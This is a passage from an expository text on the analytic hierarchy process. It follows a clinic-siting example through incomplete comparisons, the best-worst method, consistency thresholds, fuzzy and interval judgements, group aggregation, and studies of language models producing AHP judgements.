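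Real errors may not be equally large for every pair. In a 1993 experiment that Wedley describes, 144 business students estimated the proportions of five colours in a rectangle, starting from six different sets of n − 1 comparisons. The most accurate set was a star that compared every colour with the one ranked lowest. It was more accurate than the complete set of comparisons, perhaps because people find it easier to use the smaller item as the unit. Wedley considers this evidence limited and wants the experiment repeated. In a simulation by Setiawan, a chain did better, formed by ranking the items and comparing neighbours. A chain can do well if people judge neighbours much more accurately than items far apart, for instance because the nine-point scale cannot express the larger ratios.

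Simulations also suggest that people can skip many questions. Carmone, Kara and Zanakis deleted judgements from large matrices in *A Monte Carlo investigation of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices in AHP*. According to Wedley, they could remove about 57 per cent of the surplus judgements before the priorities differed significantly from those of the full matrix. For ten items, that would leave about 25 of the 45 judgements. But the full matrix can itself be inaccurate, and a difference too small to be significant can still change the winner of a close decision.

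### The best-worst method

Jafar Rezaei's best-worst method, published in 2015, fixes the pattern in advance:

1. The person names the most important and the least important criterion.
2. The person compares the most important one with each of the others.
3. The person compares each of the others with the least important one.

The comparison between the best and the worst belongs to both lists, so n criteria need 2n − 3 judgements. Seven criteria therefore need 11 judgements instead of 21.

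The original version chooses the weights that minimise the largest gap between a stated ratio and the ratio computed from the weights. With three criteria, the method uses all three comparisons and so saves none, but the clinic example still illustrates the calculation. The officer's answers of 3, 2 and 5 become 2.83, 1.83 and 5.17, each changed by 0.17. The weights are 0.646 for cost, 0.229 for access and 0.125 for room to expand, so Y still wins, by 0.508 to 0.492.

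The officer makes fewer judgements by never comparing the middle criteria with one another. With seven criteria, each of the five in the middle would have only two judgements, one against the best criterion and one against the worst, and their order would depend entirely on these. The officer can still detect contradictions, because the best-to-middle judgement multiplied by the middle-to-worst judgement should equal the best-to-worst judgement. But every check uses the same best-to-worst judgement, so if the officer thinks the best criterion is 20 times as important as the worst and the scale stops at 9, every check is affected.

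The best-worst method needs 17 judgements for ten items. Under the assumptions of the table above, least-squares weights from these judgements would have a typical error of 1.70, and 1.80 for the worst pair. The pattern with three comparisons per item does slightly better with only 15. However, the best-worst method is simpler to explain, and in Cavallo and Ishizaka's test with areas and distances it was about as precise as comparing every pair. It requires fewer judgements, but each must still be a ratio.

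### Checking the answers while they come in

Saaty's limit for the CR is too lenient when some judgements are missing. To compute the CR, one usually fills the gaps with the values that make the matrix look as consistent as possible, and this makes random answers look more consistent too. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, therefore recalculated the random index, the average inconsistency of random answers, using a million matrices for each number of gaps. For six items it falls steeply:

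| Answers given, out of 15 | Random index | Highest acceptable consistency index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.249 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.883 | 0.088 |
| 9 | 0.510 | 0.051 |
| 7 | 0.271 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.016 |

The last column is a tenth of the random index, in line with Saaty's rule. For other sizes, with n items and m missing judgements, one can multiply the random index of the complete matrix by

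1 − 2m/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The factor reaches zero when only n − 1 judgements are left, because the missing values can then always be filled in consistently if they may be any size.

Adjusting the limit for skipped pairs can change whether a set of judgements passes the consistency test. Suppose someone judges A and B, B and C, and C and D to be equally good, but A to be 4 times as good as D, and skips the other two pairs. The consistency index is 0.040, which is within the ordinary limit of 0.088 for four items but over the adjusted limit of 0.031.

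Software can use these limits to check a matrix before it is complete. Ágoston and Csató apply them to a student from the Budapest experiment who compared six summer houses. The complete matrix passes Saaty's test, and the unadjusted check gives no warning at any stage. With the adjusted limits, the seventh answer triggers a warning. The student said that the second house was 7 times as good as the fourth, but four earlier answers imply a ratio of 31.5.

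The warning does not show which of the five answers is wrong. The student could not have answered 31.5, because the scale stops at 9. Still, a warning at that point, while the earlier answers are fresh, is more useful than one after eight more questions.

A running check can also help people decide when to stop. Harker suggested letting them stop once they are satisfied with the weights, a new answer hardly changes the weights, or the order of the weights seems settled. He also devised a way to choose the next pair so that it adds the most information. Wedley combines this with a prediction of the final CR. If the predicted ratio is above 0.2, the software presents more pairs. If it is low, the person sees the priorities and may stop. For the clinic, a rule based on the scores would be better, since two sites 0.02 apart need more questions than two sites 0.3 apart, however consistent the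 answers are.

### A range instead of a number

The officer may be sure that cost is more important than room to expand, but unsure by how much. Suppose the officer will say only that the ratio lies somewhere from 4 to 5 and leaves the other five answers unchanged:

| Cost against room to expand | Weight of cost | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| 4.13 | 0.628 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
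| 5 | 0.648 | 0.491 | 0.509 |

X wins below about 4.13 and Y wins above it, so the officer's answers do not determine a winner. An ordinary calculation with 5 would not have shown this. The committee still cannot choose a site, but it now knows which question needs a more precise answer and how precise that answer has to be. If Y had led by 0.1, the winner would have been the same across the whole range, and the officer would not have needed to narrow it.

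One can also treat the answer as a probability distribution. In *Uncertainty and rank order in the analytic hierarchy process* (1987), Saaty and Luis Vargas attached an interval to each judgement and estimated how likely two alternatives are to swap ranks. If every value from 4 to 5 is equally likely for the officer, X has a 13 per cent chance of winning.

But that figure depends on the shape of the distribution. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero at 4 to a peak at 5, X's chance is under 2 per cent. If it falls in a straight line from a peak at 4 to zero at 5, the chance is 24 per cent. An officer who can't choose between 4 and 5 is unlikely to know which shape is right. Specifying probabilities therefore requires more precision than giving a range, but it produces a more informative answer if somebody can justify the probabilities, for example from the spread of repeated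 judgements.

They are most useful when all the answers are uncertain. If each of the officer's six judgements has an independent random error of about 20 per cent, X wins roughly 39 per cent of the time, so Y's lead is only weak evidence that Y is the better choice.

### Fuzzy numbers

Fuzzy AHP, which dates from the 1980s, represents a vague judgement with three numbers. The officer's "about 5" might become (4, 5, 6). Each value in that range has a membership, which measures how well it fits "about 5" and is not a probability. Membership is 1 at 5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at 4 and 6, so 4.5 has a membership of 0.5.

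A common version computes the geometric mean of each row separately for the lower, middle and upper numbers. For the cost row, with 3 for cost against access, these means are the cube roots of 12, 15 and 18, or 2.29, 2.47 and 2.62. The last step, defuzzification, turns each triple back into one number, usually by averaging. The weights become 0.647 for cost, 0.230 for access and 0.123 for room. Y wins by 0.508 to 0.492, almost the same as the 0.509 to 0.491 result without fuzzy numbers. The final scores no longer show that the officer was unsure.

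In 2007, Saaty and Liem Tran argued against making AHP judgements fuzzy. They said the judgements are already fuzzy, because a person who picks 5 is choosing an approximate value from a short list, and the surplus comparisons help to absorb the errors. They saw no proof that making the numbers fuzzier tends to bring the priorities closer to the truth, and argued that it may make good judgements worse.

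Supporters of fuzzy AHP reply that a single number cannot show how sure somebody is. In ordinary AHP, an officer who is certain of 5 and one who would accept anything from 3 to 7 enter the same judgement. This is a fair point, and surplus comparisons do not address it, because they can reveal contradictions but not doubt. However, it supports keeping the range until the end, and most of the benefit is lost when the method reduces the range to an average. The width of the range also often comes from a standard conversion table, in which case it does not describe the person's doubt.

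Meixner, Hackl and Haas (2020), in *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities*, do keep the range, and use it to show disagreement within a group. Eight experts weighted criteria for the sustainability of vegetable oils. For each criterion, the lowest, average and highest of the eight weights became a fuzzy number:

| Oil | Usual group score | Fuzzy score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional palm oil | 0.21 | (0.06, 0.22, 0.53) |
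| Certified palm oil | 0.36 | (0.10, 0.36, 0.89) |
| Rapeseed oil | 0.43 | (0.13, 0.42, 0.97) |

The ranges are far too wide, and they overlap so much that any of the three oils might seem able to come first. Rapeseed oil's highest share under any single criterion is 0.60, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. The score of 0.97 arises because the calculation combines the highest weights from different experts, which add up to well over 1. Computing each expert's scores separately and reporting the lowest and highest would show the disagreement without exaggerating it. Meixner and colleagues recommend the usual ways of combining judgements when a group has to make an actual decision.

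### Asking only for the order

Ordinal methods use rankings instead of ratios. The officer ranks cost first, access second and room to expand third. Many sets of weights fit this order, from all the weight on cost to a third on each criterion. If the officer's judgements of the sites stay the same, X's score can be anything from 0.333 to 0.628, depending on the weights.

The centroid method picks the middle of this set, which is why X won by 0.509 to 0.491 when the committee used it earlier. If all the weights that fit the order are equally likely, X wins with about 60 per cent of them. The method removes the need for precise answers by assuming that the officer's true weights are near the middle, but the officer's ratios suggest they are not.

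A little more ordinal information can change which option is favoured. Suppose the officer adds that the gap between cost and access is larger than the gap between access and room. This rules out every set of weights in which access gets more than a third. X now wins with only about 40 per cent of the remaining sets, so Y is favoured instead, although the officer has given no ratios for the criteria. Neither figure settles the choice, but an officer who distrusts ratios may find both questions easier to answer honestly.

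### Groups with partial answers

Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, tested the same two kinds of question for whole groups. They did not use AHP but an additive model in which every member scores the alternatives from 0 to 1. In each of 2,000 random problems per setting, the program drew 10,000 sets of scores that fitted what the members had said, and counted how many alternatives could come first. The table gives the averages when all members count equally:

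| What the members provide | 3 members, 5 alternatives | 9 members, 20 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1 | 1 |
| Order of the alternatives and of the gaps between neighbours | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| Order of the alternatives only | 2.62 | 4.56 |

Ranking the gaps recovers about half of the loss from giving up exact scores in the smaller group, and about three quarters in the larger group. A committee could use such questions to reduce twenty sites to about two, then make the more precise ratio judgements only for the final choice.

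Doubt about how much weight each member should have makes the result far less certain. When the nine members' weights could take any values, an average of 14 of the 20 alternatives could come first, even with exact scores. These simulated members had completely unrelated preferences. More agreement between members reduced the number of possible winners, so a real committee would probably do better.

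*Aggregating Pair-wise Comparisons Given in Scales of Different Detail Degree* (Tsyganok and Andriichuk, 2014) describes a procedure that lets each expert decide how precise to be. For every pair, the expert first answers "more", "less" or "no idea", and can then refine the answer in steps, up to a scale with eight grades. Finer answers get more weight, with an answer on an eight-grade scale counting three times as much as a plain "more" or "less". In an experiment, participants compared factors that affected a goal they knew well, and then ranked three unlabelled sets of priorities by how well they matched their own views. The set from the new procedure came first for 41 participants, the set from the usual nine-grade scale for 12, and the set from a five-grade scale for 10.

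The new procedure also showed participants a picture of each ratio and computed the priorities differently, so the choice of scale may not explain its success. It also mishandles ties. Tsyganok and Andriichuk treat "equal" as no more informative than a refusal to answer, but an officer who calls cost and access equally important has given a definite ratio of 1.

A group can also divide the questions among its members. Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-wise Comparisons* that three experts who each compare a single pair can together link four items. This saves a lot of time if the experts are estimating the same facts, but it would work badly on the clinic committee. If the officer compared cost with access, the doctor access with room, and the planner cost with room, their answers would be 3, 8 and 1/3. The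 first two answers imply that cost is 24 times as important as room, while the planner's answer makes it only a third as important. The answers conflict because the three members want different things, not because any of them made a mistake.

### Judgements from language models

A language model can fill in any number of matrices without fatigue. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called LEGAL-AHP to compare such judgements with those of people. Ten pairs of law students each worked on two of five types of legal question, such as whether a judge may ethically do something. They chose criteria, compared them and computed an answer. Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations as invalid or inconsistent, leaving 60 questions. When told to follow all the steps of AHP, GPT-4o-mini agreed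 with the students' decisions in 80 per cent of cases, and three small open models in 48 to 69 per cent. Measured against the official answers, the AHP instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73 to 78 per cent but lowered that of the other three. All four models are small and dated, so current ones may do much better. The benchmark also uses questions with official answers, which don't exist for judgements such as how much the officer cares about cost.

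Some systems also repair the model's matrices automatically. In *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an optimisation step brought every matrix from a weak model below the CR limit of 0.1, while none passed under a rival method in which several copies of the model debated. Passing does not show that the judgements are right, since the same step could make random answers consistent. Ranking quality is better evidence than the CR, and it fell from 0.993 to 0.977 out of 1 when the step was left out, but this was tested in only one task, about hotels. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) also repairs inconsistent matrices, and its results bear on Saaty's objection to fuzzy numbers. Models picked the better of two responses in 620 pairs with known correct choices, and fuzzy judgements were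 usually at least as accurate as ordinary ones. For one model, accuracy rose from 81.4 to 83.6 per cent. The width of each fuzzy number depended on the model's stated confidence, so the gain may come from this extra information, which ordinary AHP does not collect.
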